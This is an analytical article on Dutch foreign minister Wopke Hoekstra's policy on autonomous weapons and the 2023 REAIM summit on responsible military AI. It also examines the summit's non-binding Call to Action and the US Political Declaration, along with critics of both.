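# Wopke Hoekstra and the 2023 REAIM summit on responsible military AI

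## Hoekstra and Dutch policy on autonomous weapons before the summit, to early 2023

Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) is a series of international summits on the military use of artificial intelligence. The Dutch government held the first in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra as host and South Korea as co-host. The summit ended with a non-binding Call to Action. By then states had spent nine years discussing autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention without agreeing on a treaty. Much of the argument about the summit is over whether a broad, voluntary conversation about military AI helps to bring about binding rules on weapons or replaces them.

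Hoekstra became Dutch finance minister in October 2017 and foreign minister in January 2022, and for part of his time in these posts he also led the Christian Democratic party, the CDA. He left in September 2023 to become the European Union's climate commissioner, an office he still held in November 2026 (Südtirol News, *Hoekstra sieht “Defizite” bei Österreichs Klimazielen*). In about twenty months as foreign minister, he put his name to a new Dutch position on autonomous weapons and hosted a summit that his predecessor had planned.

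### Terms and forums

Military AI is any military use of artificial intelligence, including software that is not a weapon, such as programs that sift drone footage or rank courses of action for a commander. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, and it need not contain any AI. In an October 2022 debate, Kajsa Ollongren, defence minister alongside Hoekstra, gave the example of a sea mine, which does not think but acts without a human (Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2022).

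States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. Talks began there in 2014, and since 2017 they have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group), which meets several times a year. The CCW works by consensus, so Russia, or any other party, can block a protocol that everyone else wants. States frustrated by this rule negotiated separate treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which the United States, Russia and China have not joined.

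A treaty or protocol binds the states that join it under international law, and other states can hold them to their duties. A political declaration is not legally binding, so a government can endorse one quickly and ignore it later without breaking the law. This is also why governments that would never sign a treaty will often sign a declaration.

### From the 2015 advice to the end of 2021

Dutch policy centres on the concept of "meaningful human control". Two government advisory bodies made it the focus of a joint report in October 2015: the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV), which covers foreign policy in general, and the CAVV, a committee of international law specialists. The government replied on 4 March 2016 that humans must always remain in the "wider loop" of decision-making.

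In 2021 the ministers of defence and foreign affairs restated the position and clarified how wide that loop was in a letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2021). In their account, people program the characteristics of the targets, choose the weapon, estimate the likely collateral damage, decide to launch and afterwards assess the effects. Between launch and assessment, the weapon acts within limits that people set beforehand. On this reading, a weapon could strike a target that no person had individually selected and still be under meaningful human control. The ministers defined a "fully autonomous" weapon as one that is not under such control, so in Dutch usage "fully" refers more to the human role than to the machine's capabilities.

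The letter was a response to Salima Belhaj, a member of parliament for the liberal party D66, who had published a policy paper on autonomous weapons that June. She asked for six things:

- a treaty that bans fully autonomous weapons and guarantees meaningful human control over the rest
- pressure on other states to write legal reviews of new weapons into national law
- an explicit list of the steps in targeting that a human must perform
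- no Dutch, EU or NATO money for fully autonomous weapons
- data recorders on every autonomous weapon that the Netherlands buys or develops
- attention to such weapons whenever the government informs parliament about a military mission

The ministers sympathised with her on the treaty but made no commitment. They counted about thirty states in favour of a ban, including Austria and Pakistan, and placed the Netherlands with the United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden among the states that thought existing law was sufficient for the time being but needed guidance. They added that disputes over whether to have a treaty were hindering progress on substance.

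Defence minister Henk Kamp stated the same position more bluntly on 10 December 2021, in his answers in Boswijk and Kamp's *Vragen van het lid Boswijk (CDA) aan de Minister van Defensie* (2021). He said the government rejected fully autonomous weapons, but that they were in effect already banned because nobody could use them lawfully. He saw little sense in calling for new rules while states disagreed about basic concepts such as human control.

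Kamp was defending a position that came from the AIV and CAVV, which had just abandoned it. Two days earlier they had updated their 2015 report with *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Importance of Regulation and Investment*, in which they called for an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons. They also held that the Netherlands needed partially autonomous weapons, for instance against hypersonic missiles too fast for humans to react to, and that these should be lawful under meaningful human control. The update came too late for the CCW's review conference, which opened on 13 December, and the Dutch delegation went there with the old position. Parliament debated Belhaj's paper the same day. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2021) records that Jeroen van Wijngaarden of the conservative-liberal VVD warned against siding with Pakistan and Zimbabwe on a treaty instead of with NATO.

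### The letter of 17 June 2022

The new report was awaiting a government response when Hoekstra took office. In March Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), in *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, told parliament that their departments needed more time to agree on a response and promised one for mid-April. The response did not come until June, and Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), in *Letter of 17 June 2022 to the House of Representatives*, called it the new basis of government policy on autonomous weapons.

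Hoekstra and Ollongren first described four positions in the international debate. Some states think existing law is adequate. A second group wants the law clarified but will not back a ban, and the ministers wrote that the Netherlands had long belonged to this group. A third wants to ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, and a fourth wants to ban a large number of autonomous weapons outright. The ministers did not say where the Netherlands now stood, but what they went on to accept places it in the third group.

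The ministers first adopted "in full" the recommendation to pursue a prohibition of fully autonomous weapons, for example in a new CCW protocol. The ban would aim to preserve human judgment and would cover weapons that cannot be used in accordance with international law. Its definition had to exclude two systems the Dutch forces rely on, the Goalkeeper, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships against missiles, and the Patriot air defence system, without being so narrow that the ban had no effect. All the states developing such weapons would have to join. The Dutch military also had to remain free to research fully autonomous weapons, because an adversary might field them.

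For the partially autonomous weapons that would remain legal, the ministers backed regulation based on human control. They reasoned that the law of war obliges the people who plan, authorise or carry out an attack to tell civilians from combatants, take precautions and keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain, so a person must be able to exercise judgment. The advisers had proposed criteria for human control: the nature of the target, how long the weapon operates, over what area, in what circumstances, and how well people and machine work together. Hoekstra and Ollongren called these a good basis for regulation but would not endorse any definition of meaningful human control. They argued that an incoming missile over open sea calls for a different degree of control from a chaotic fight in a crowded city, and that no single definition would suit both.

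The proposed ban is rather weak if it covers only weapons that cannot be used lawfully, because in practice each state decides for itself which weapons those are. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to review new weapons for legality. The AIV and CAVV wanted the government to press for national laws on these reviews and for compulsory publication of the results. This was the one recommendation that the ministers accepted only in part. They would urge other states to hold reviews and to share the results where possible. They refused compulsory full disclosure, citing state security and commercial confidentiality, and thought that each state should choose whether to legislate.

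The ministers readily accepted most of the other advice. They agreed that the AI in partially autonomous weapons must be explainable, that designers should build in human control from the start, and that the Netherlands should develop such weapons with its allies without becoming wholly dependent on any of them. They promised only to look into strict liability for states, meaning responsibility without proof of fault.

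In December, Kamp had seen little point in asking for new rules before states agreed on the concepts. Hoekstra and Ollongren now asked for a binding ban, although states still had not agreed on them. This was a real shift for a NATO member that had sided with Washington and London a year earlier. The legal content changed much less, because the ban would spell out what the government already took the law to be, and the advisers themselves had described the task as specifying existing rules. The ministers still wanted to negotiate in the CCW, where any opponent could block a ban. They acknowledged the growing calls to leave it but answered that a treaty without the major military powers would probably not be effective.

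### The debate of 5 October 2022

Members of parliament pressed Hoekstra on this point. Jasper van Dijk of the Socialist Party, also speaking for Labour, asked what Hoekstra would do if Russia vetoed a CCW protocol, and suggested starting a treaty with willing states such as Belgium, Switzerland, Brazil and Mexico. Belhaj also wanted a parallel process. Derk Boswijk, from Hoekstra's own party, would accept a treaty only together with NATO. Peter Valstar of the VVD asked the government not to publicly support a ban until it was clear which weapons it would cover. He also wanted any agreement to include verification that potential adversaries would submit to as well.

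Hoekstra said he wanted both regulation and realism, and he spent much of the hour arguing against whoever had spoken last. He told the sceptics that difficulty was no excuse for not trying. He told Belhaj and Van Dijk that a ban was only worth having if nearly every state signed it and others could check and enforce compliance. He later said that without enforcement "you have nothing" apart from a good feeling. He drew a comparison with nuclear weapons, saying that the government wanted a world without them but that a NATO without them would almost certainly have faced blackmail. Belhaj was uneasy and asked whether he was changing the government's position, which he denied.

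Her best objection was that trying the CCW first would have been sensible, but years had passed and it had not worked. Hoekstra replied that he hoped the horrors of the war in Ukraine might push governments to talk, and that his closest partners at the UN, among them France, Germany, Spain and Italy, were largely the same countries as in NATO. Neither point explains how to get past a Russian veto. His doubts about a treaty among willing states are easier to defend, since such a treaty would leave the largest military powers unbound. But Van Dijk replied that the Netherlands had kept to the bans on landmines and cluster munitions even though other states ignored them.

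Hoekstra was more specific than the June letter on whether autonomous weapons may target people. Van Dijk had cited the Red Cross, which wants a rule that they never may. Hoekstra disagreed, saying that the law of war separates combatants from non-combatants and that the rules for autonomous weapons should follow it. He left the question of where in the chain of decisions human judgment is required to the experts, who disagreed, and called much of the field *terra incognita*.

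Ollongren answered that the Dutch forces had no fully autonomous weapons. With the Goalkeeper, she said, people decide where to aim it and whether it may fire automatically, and they can stop it. She then described advice from her ministry's own weapons lawyers on loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. One type attacks only on a human order. A second selects and attacks targets by itself, though a person may still be able to call it off, and a third does so with no such check. The lawyers had fewer objections to the first type. Belhaj had observed that someone can adjust a partially autonomous weapon until it comes very close to a fully autonomous one. If so, the verification Hoekstra demanded would be hard to achieve even among states that wanted it.

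### Why a summit on all military AI

Van Dijk and Belhaj both wanted autonomous weapons on the agenda of the conference planned for February. Hoekstra said he was in favour but would have to see how to do it. He said the ministry organised about one international conference a year and had picked this subject because it was dangerous and received little attention, but he warned that the summit would not come close to solving the problem.

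The plan for a conference predated Hoekstra's time in office. In a letter of 11 October 2021, his predecessor Ben Knapen announced a conference on new technology and arms control for the end of 2022, with AI as its focus, and left the final decision on its aims to the next government (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2021). Knapen presented it as a way to carry out a parliamentary motion of April 2019, which had asked the government to promote a treaty "or other binding international rules" on new potential weapons of mass destruction (Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues, *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s*, 2019). The motion did not mention AI or autonomous weapons.

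Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) instead traced the summit to a 2021 motion calling for a treaty on autonomous weapons. This appears to be a mistake. The ministers cited the 2019 motion in their letters to parliament before the summit and again afterwards, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023) of 23 June. Officials at the foreign ministry, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken (2023), also cited it in an internal note of 12 January. Dutch News may have been thinking of Belhaj's paper, which asked for such a treaty in 2021 but was not a motion. The 2019 motion is, if anything, more awkward for the government, because parliament had asked for binding rules and the ministers reported that they were carrying out this request through a conference that would not produce any.

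On 8 July 2022, three weeks after their letter on autonomous weapons, Hoekstra and Ollongren defined the summit's subject in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022). It would cover AI in military operations, including both the use of force and the analysis and decisions that lead up to it. They were already talking with seventeen countries about possible results. They ruled out using the summit to reach decisions on autonomous weapons outside the CCW.

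Hoekstra and the defence minister gave their fullest explanation of the summit's broad scope on 26 January 2023, three weeks before it opened, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023) (Kamerstuk 33 694, no. 67). They wrote that weapons were only part of the matter. AI would be decisive in data analysis, decision support and intelligence gathering, and those uses also carried risks such as unpredictable systems, loss of human control and escalation. Because civilian companies did most of the development, companies and universities had to take part along with governments. The ministers also wanted to show why armed forces needed AI, and a meeting about banning weapons would have done little to serve that aim.

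These are decent reasons, and the breadth also had a diplomatic use that the ministers did not state. A government that opposed any treaty on autonomous weapons could still come to The Hague and sign something. But the broader scope also meant aiming for less. Knapen had wanted a concrete step towards international agreements on norms for military AI, while Hoekstra and Ollongren now hoped for a joint final declaration, followed by a dialogue about the importance of such agreements.

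## What Hoekstra argued at the summit, 15 and 16 February 2023

Hoekstra and Ollongren hosted the opening on 15 February at the World Forum, a conference centre in The Hague. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) reported that about 2,000 people attended from governments, companies, universities, think tanks and civil society. South Korea, the co-host, had encouraged other governments to take part. Its foreign minister, Park Jin, announces in the Government of the Netherlands' *Wrap up video REAIM Conference 15-16 february 2023* (2023) that his country will host the second summit.

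The organisers did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. They invited China, which Dutch officials called a key player in technology and AI, according to AFP's *Killer AI?* (2023). Ukraine did not attend, according to Sterling's *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (Reuters, 2023).

Counts of the countries present range from 50 to 100, mostly because they measure different things. Before the summit and on its first day, news agencies reported that 50 states were taking part, for instance in AFP's *Dutch forum takes aim at 'worrying' AI uses in war* (2023). At the close, Hoekstra said that people from more than 80 countries had attended and that more than 60 countries had endorsed the Call to Action. The organisers later claimed 2,500 attendees from 100 countries and 80 government representatives, in a post that appears in Gizmodo's *Over 2,500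 people attended REAIM*. Only the figure of 60 measures political support, since the figure of 100 includes any country with at least one attendee, even a student or salesperson.

The Government of the Netherlands' *About REAIM 2023* lists three themes for the programme: "mythbusting" AI, its responsible deployment and use, and the frameworks for governing it. The Government of the Netherlands' *Diverse programme international summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes plans for more than 35 break-out sessions, a fictional scenario for experts to discuss, and a hall where several dozen companies would show their products. The programme included autonomous weapons, since one session was titled "Regulating Slaughterbots". Rappler reported that Hoekstra told foreign journalists the summit would not replace the CCW debate on such weapons but would look at other aspects of military AI.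 One of his examples was using AI to identify legitimate targets, which is closely related to autonomous weapons.

### The opening address

Hoekstra (2023) began *Speech Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the opening of the REAIM Summit* with three sentences about AI's potential to revolutionise war, its risks, and the need for international guidelines. He then revealed that ChatGPT, which was less than three months old, had written them. This gave the audience a sense of the chatbot's speed. It also showed, perhaps less intentionally, how commonplace the case for guidelines had become. Hoekstra was encouraged that the program had combined what many people knew, because the experts in the room could do the same.

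His main example was a missile hitting an apartment building. He said AI could show rescuers where survivors might be, or could have intercepted the missile, but it could also destroy within seconds. He said only prudence had prevented nuclear escalation in recent decades, and asked what would happen once technology could make decisions faster than anyone can think. He quoted a warning by Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt that without agreed limits "the compulsion to act first may overwhelm the need to act wisely".

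In a nuclear crisis, each side fears that the other will strike first, and leaders need time to check whether a warning is real. If software shortens that time, or if one side merely believes that the enemy's software has done so, waiting becomes more dangerous. This is the best argument in the speech, and it suggests fairly specific limits, such as limits on AI in nuclear command and control, but Hoekstra did not propose any. He also gave prudence too much credit, since his remarks to parliament about nuclear blackmail four months earlier implied that deterrence also played a part.

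The nuclear comparison conveys how much is at stake, but it is a poor guide to controlling AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, written for the US think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed past attempts to restrict weapons. They point out that few states can build nuclear weapons, so few have to agree on limits, whereas AI is widely available and mostly civilian. They liken AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and a pledge of "no AI" in war to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century.

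Hoekstra wanted states to begin by asking what AI is and who is responsible for its actions. Until they had answers, he said, they could not set common standards or allocate responsibility. This was close to Kamp's reasoning of 2021, which Hoekstra and Ollongren had set aside when they backed a ban. Defining AI may be the wrong place to start. Scharre and Lamberth call its definition fuzzy and open to many interpretations, and a rule on autonomous weapons does not need one, because it depends on whether a person selects the target. Hoekstra answered the question of responsibility himself the next day, when he said that people must take responsibility at all times for the technology they create and for decisions about life and death.

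He said that states had banned expanding bullets and biological and chemical weapons, and had agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, only after people had developed these weapons and suffered from them. AI was different, he argued, because it "has not been unleashed on the battlefield", which gave states time. He asked the delegates to follow their predecessors, who had met in The Hague in 1899 and 1907 and laid the groundwork for an international system based on law.

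The 1899 conference is an awkward example for him. According to Scharre and Lamberth, its delegates acted early to restrict gas-filled projectiles and weapons dropped from balloons, and rightly expected both to cause trouble. But the rules did not cover gas released from canisters, and Germany exploited this gap in the First World War. The delegates also failed to foresee how futile defence against air attack would be, and in the Second World War states bombed undefended cities despite the legal prohibition. The rules failed, although they were early, because the delegates had guessed wrongly about how the weapons would develop. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early rules work better when they address what a weapon is meant to do rather than its technical details.

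### The round table and the closing speech

On the second day, in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit Ministerial Round Table*, Hoekstra (2023) cited a better precedent, the 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which prohibits lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. He said states had stopped these weapons before anyone produced or deployed them. With AI, he argued, states again stood "on the brink of full-scale deployment" and again had time to act.

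Hoekstra did not want to treat AI as states had treated blinding lasers in 1995. The name "blinding laser" describes the harm, he said, whereas AI is "no more than a code that by nature is neither good nor evil" and could make the world safer. He therefore argued that efforts to deal with it had to be "very different from traditional arms control". He also admitted to his fellow ministers that they were laypeople, and that many of them did not know the subject well and found it hard to picture the consequences, but said they were the ones who could make deals.

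In *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* (2023), Hoekstra repeated the admission more bluntly, saying that of the 2,000 people present, the politicians knew the least about AI. He said his ignorance made him uncomfortable but also gave him a sense of urgency. He left the open questions to a planned Global Commission and finished with a verse by ChatGPT.

In the same speech he said that AI was "much more about risk management" than arms control. He did not define risk management, but he seems to have meant that armed forces would adopt AI and work to make accidents and misuse less likely, whereas arms control restricts what they may have or do. The contrast is less sharp than he suggested, since Scharre and Lamberth also count non-binding agreements and limits on use as arms control. Managing risk is also an odd aim for an army. Kenneth Payne, a professor of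 strategy at King's College London, says in the Government of the Netherlands video that civilians try to minimise risk, but that in war "you have to take risks". A commander may well accept the danger of faulty software to avoid losing to an enemy with faster software.

Hoekstra also told the closing session that, in the technology of warfare, "for the first time in history we are ahead of the future". His own laser example contradicts this. When the protocol took effect in July 1998, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said it was the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that states had banned a weapon before its deployment. The ICRC's press release appears in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998).

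Hoekstra's argument across the three speeches runs roughly as follows:

1. Most bans on weapons came only after the weapons had done terrible harm.
2. Armed forces have not yet fully deployed AI.
3. States can therefore agree on rules before the harm occurs, as they did with blinding lasers.
4. AI is general-purpose code with many good uses, so states cannot ban it as they banned those lasers.
5. They should instead manage its risks through common standards for responsible use.

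Hoekstra was right that a ban on all military AI would be hopeless, and nobody important was asking for one. His claim that AI had not reached the battlefield is doubtful, and so is his view of what the laser ban implies.

### AI in Ukraine and Libya

Six days before the opening, however, Hoekstra had told journalists, "You already see that AI is being used" in Russia's war against Ukraine, according to AFP. Sterling reported that Ukraine had used facial recognition and AI-assisted targeting. Armed forces were also using AI for reconnaissance, surveillance and analysis. The Dutch government had deliberately included such uses in the summit's subject, so his claim at the summit was wrong about the technology it was meant to discuss. In the opening address he mentioned Ukraine, but spoke of drones and cyberattacks without connecting them with AI.

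The claim is easier to defend if he meant weapons that use AI to choose their own targets. The best-known possible case came from Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts described an offensive a year earlier, in which the UN-backed government's forces drove back Khalifa Haftar's troops. Rešlová reproduces the passage in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study for the ICRC. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and can steer itself by machine vision. The panel added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

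Several news outlets took this to mean that robots had probably hunted people on their own for the first time. The journalist James Vincent, whose article Rešlová also reproduces, replied that the panel had not written that autonomous weapons killed anyone, and that it was unclear whether the drones had attacked without a connection. One analyst he interviewed, Kallenborn, thought the panel heavily implied the use of machine learning. Another, Jack McDonald of King's College London, agreed that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but did not think anyone knew whether it had. Long-range missiles and howitzers had hit the same troops, which made it even harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also treats autonomous use as possible and deaths as uncertain.

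So Hoekstra could fairly have said that nobody had confirmed a killing by an AI weapon acting alone. But Kallenborn also remarked that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or software is controlling it. If he is right, governments could miss when such weapons come into use, and "not yet" is a weak reason to think there is time.

His phrase at the round table about the brink of full-scale deployment was more accurate and is enough for his argument, though it leaves states less room to act early. Scharre and Lamberth note that early bans can be easier because states' forces do not yet depend on the technology and officials have less reason to defend it. By February 2023 it was probably too late for an early ban on AI in intelligence analysis and targeting support, but it may not have been too late for one on weapons that select human targets by themselves.

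### What the laser ban supports

Hoekstra contrasted the laser ban with AI because code is neither good nor evil, but the same is true of lasers. In 1995 armed forces were using them to measure distances, mark targets and communicate. The US defense secretary, William Perry, called them "absolutely vital to our modern military" in the same statement that backed a ban on blinding weapons. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), written by an ICRC lawyer who followed the negotiations, describes how the negotiators took care to protect these uses and accepted that legitimate lasers might sometimes blind people by accident. They banned one kind of laser weapon without banning the technology. Hoekstra compared that weapon with AI as a whole, when its proper counterpart is a particular kind of AI weapon.

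Human Rights Watch's 2015 memo *Precedent for Preemption* uses the laser ban in the same way to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Whoever drafted Hoekstra's speech had probably read it. He quoted descriptions of blinding lasers by three different speakers at the 1995 conference: "inhumane", "abhorrent to the conscience of humanity" and "unacceptable in the modern world". The memo has the same quotations in the same order. Hoekstra did not go on to call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, although such a ban was by then Dutch policy. He did not mention autonomous weapons or the CCW in any of the three speeches. The ministers had decided to keep decisions on such weapons in the CCW, but he could still have restated his own government's position.

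The laser ban also took more work, and came later, than he suggested. Sweden and Switzerland first proposed a rule in 1986, when most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC held four meetings of experts and then lobbied governments. In January 1995 the United States still opposed any protocol. That spring a Chinese company, Norinco, offered for sale a laser that it advertised as able to injure enemy soldiers' eyes. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the United States had prototypes of at least five laser weapons, and its military had sent two of them to the Gulf War but not used them. On 31 August the US government approved a contract for fifty more prototypes of one model. Doswald-Beck thought the imminent sales helped, because governments could no longer dismiss the problem as remote. After pressure from campaigners and members of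 Congress, the United States changed its position three weeks before the conference.

The protocol is part of the CCW, so its ban was a binding one that states adopted by consensus after the main opponent gave way. Hoekstra could have cited it in October 2022, when Belhaj told him that the CCW had failed. The example would not have settled the matter, because the ban required little of the states that accepted it.

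Crootof (2015), a law professor, explains why in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, a reply to the Human Rights Watch memo. She lists twelve conditions that favour a successful ban and finds that only one, pressure from civil society, clearly helps a ban on autonomous weapons. States that gave up blinding lasers could still use dazzlers, which blind temporarily and often serve the same purpose. Autonomous weapons can do things that no other weapon can, especially where people would die or react too slowly. Some were already in use. Violations would also be hard to detect, because autonomy is hidden in the software.

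Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, compared the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons. They found that campaigners against autonomous weapons also lack a distinct object to ban, because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, to varying degrees. Blinding lasers and landmines cause characteristic injuries that campaigners could use to turn the public against them, but autonomous weapons do not.

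These are good reasons to doubt that states could copy the laser protocol, but they do not justify settling for voluntary norms. Crootof wanted a new framework convention, with protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation. Rosert and Sauer proposed a binding duty to keep weapons under meaningful human control, instead of a ban on a category of weapons. Their proposal fits Hoekstra's views fairly well, because he had said before the summit that he wanted humans to be part of decisions about life and death. A duty of human control would require that involvement without anyone having to define AI.

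The best case for a voluntary approach comes from Scharre and Lamberth, who find that an agreement's legal status has had little or no bearing on its success. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, but they have kept to informal arrangements such as the Australia Group, which restricts exports of technology for making chemical and biological weapons. Scharre and Lamberth think armies hold back mostly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. But they find that an agreement needs a clear rule, such as "no gas", and that rules allowing a weapon only in some circumstances have tended to collapse in wartime. This evidence suggests that a voluntary pledge on military AI could work if it named something specific that armed forces would not do, but Hoekstra did not name any such limit in his speeches.

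## The Call to Action, the United States declaration and their critics

The Call to Action that governments endorsed on the second day has no such limit either. It has a short preamble on the promise and risks of military AI, followed by 25 points. In the first 16, the endorsers mostly recognise, affirm or note things. In the other nine, under the heading "Our call to action", their only explicit commitment is to continue "the global dialogue" (point 17). In most of the remaining eight, they ask states to train people and share what they learn, academics to do research, and companies to share good practice as far as trade secrets and national security allow.

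In point 6 of the Call to Action, the endorsers write that they "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when using military AI. This holds people accountable for decisions but does not require a person to make them. A commander could launch a weapon that picks its own targets and answer for the results afterwards. The endorsers also did not specify who is responsible if the software is at fault.

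According to point 8, armed forces that adopt AI too late may suffer "a military disadvantage", while those that adopt it too early, without enough research and testing, may cause "inadvertent harm". The endorsers propose to exchange lessons about reducing risk. Point 8 describes the dilemma fairly and fits Hoekstra's view of the subject as risk management. But it also gives governments a reason to hurry, and they can use it to justify almost any pace of adoption.

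Point 12 calls for safeguards and human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". This could mean that people tire and react slowly, so engineers must design safeguards around these limits. It could also mean that someone with two seconds to react cannot really supervise a machine, in which case the duty of oversight shrinks as weapons get faster. Courthouse News compared the clause with a remark at the summit by Jörg Vollmer, a retired German general, who said that "the human always has to make the decision" but added that there were exceptions.

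In point 19, the endorsers invite states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles on responsible military AI. Each state decides what these contain. The United States already had such principles, as did NATO, so the invitation mattered mainly to countries that had not yet written any.

The Call to Action prohibits nothing, sets no deadlines and includes no way to verify what its endorsers do. It does not mention autonomous weapons or the CCW, and the word "weapon" does not appear in it. It refers to human oversight rather than meaningful human control.

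### Who endorsed it

The Government of the Netherlands (2023) listed 57 endorsers, including the United States, China, Britain and France, so Hoekstra's figure of more than 60 was slightly too high. On 11 April, he and Ollongren put the number at "almost 60" in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg (D66) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2023). The figure of 60 in Associated Press' *U.S. launches artificial intelligence military use initiative* (2023) is a reasonable approximation.

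China backed the text at the first summit but not at the second, in Seoul, as CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports. Some later reports get this wrong. Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*, for example, says China was not among the roughly 60 countries that backed a text at the first two summits. Russia was not invited in 2023 and is not on that year's list of supporters.

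*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a commentary in the American Journal of International Law, points out that Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa are also missing from the list. So are Austria, Mexico, Costa Rica and Pakistan, which all wanted more than a voluntary text. The list therefore lacks both some opponents and some of the keenest supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Courthouse News counted twenty countries that attended the summit but had not signed by the end of it. Their reasons were not clear.

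Endorsing the Call to Action required little of a government. According to the Dutch government's *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories*, the listed countries underline the need to put responsible AI "higher on the political agenda" and to promote initiatives that help do so.

### The United States declaration

Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, launched the Political Declaration on the last day of the summit. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces its 12 points, which are much more specific than the Call to Action. Under the declaration, states should review military AI for legality and have senior officials oversee the uses with the most serious consequences. They should train the people who use it, give each system a well-defined purpose, test it throughout its life and be able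 to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Much of this came from principles the Pentagon and NATO had already adopted, so the United States was largely asking other countries to follow its own practice.

In one point of its declaration, the United States proposed that states keep people in control of every step critical to making and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. Hoekstra had raised the danger of nuclear escalation a day earlier without proposing a limit. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same pledge at a 2022 conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United States was now asking every state to accept it. Zachary Kallenborn, the weapons analyst who had commented on the Libyan drones, told the Associated Press that nuclear weapons were easily the highest risk in this field.

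By the autumn of 2023 the State Department had not announced a single endorser. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first thirty or so on 1 November, after negotiations that had changed the text. The new version, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* reproduces, has ten measures and six commitments. These are the main differences:

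| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans control all actions critical to decisions on their use | No mention |
| Human judgment | Personnel exercise care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Personnel exercise "appropriate care" |
| Switching off | States design systems so that they can deactivate them | Deactivation is an example of a suitable safeguard |
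| Exports | Future talks should cover exports of military AI | No mention |
| Over-trust in machines | No mention | Training should reduce it |
| Design records | Auditable | Auditable by, and transparent to, a state's own defence personnel |
| Civilians | No mention of using AI to protect them | States should consider using AI to protect them better |

Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, explains that the nuclear point was dropped because many of the new endorsers feared that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimise them. He regrets this but considers the other changes improvements or trivial. That seems too generous, because the phrase about human judgment was the closest thing in the declaration to meaningful human control. The revised text still asks that users be able to make informed judgments, but only as a goal of their training. Depp also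 thinks the endorsers dropped their promise to keep talking, but they moved it to the list of commitments.

Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, went through the revised text measure by measure. Both worked for the US military, and Steene had helped to develop the declaration. They stress that it adds no legal obligations and that "military AI capabilities" covers payroll and promotions as well as weapons. They explain that the endorsers promised to minimise only "unintended" bias because an army might deliberately build a preference into software that screens people for promotion, for example to get more air defence officers. They also confirm that states need not let outsiders audit their systems. A government could therefore break its promises without other governments finding out.

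Even so, the declaration differed from the Call to Action in ways that mattered. The endorsers said they would apply the measures to their own armed forces, including to autonomous systems, and publish some information about how they did so. The United States also gave them something to do. In March 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), more than 150 officials from 60 countries met near Washington for two days, behind closed doors. They set up three working groups:

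- The United States and Bahrain led one on testing and technical safeguards.
- Canada and Portugal led one on training and on documenting how systems work.
- Austria led one on legal review, supervision by senior officials and bias.

Of the 60 countries attending, 46 had endorsed the United States declaration and 14 came as observers. By October 2024 close to 60 had endorsed it, DefenseScoop reported. China was not among the first 45 endorsers when the South China Morning Post reported on them in November 2023. The declaration thus had more content than the Call to Action and about as many supporters, but it lacked China's endorsement.

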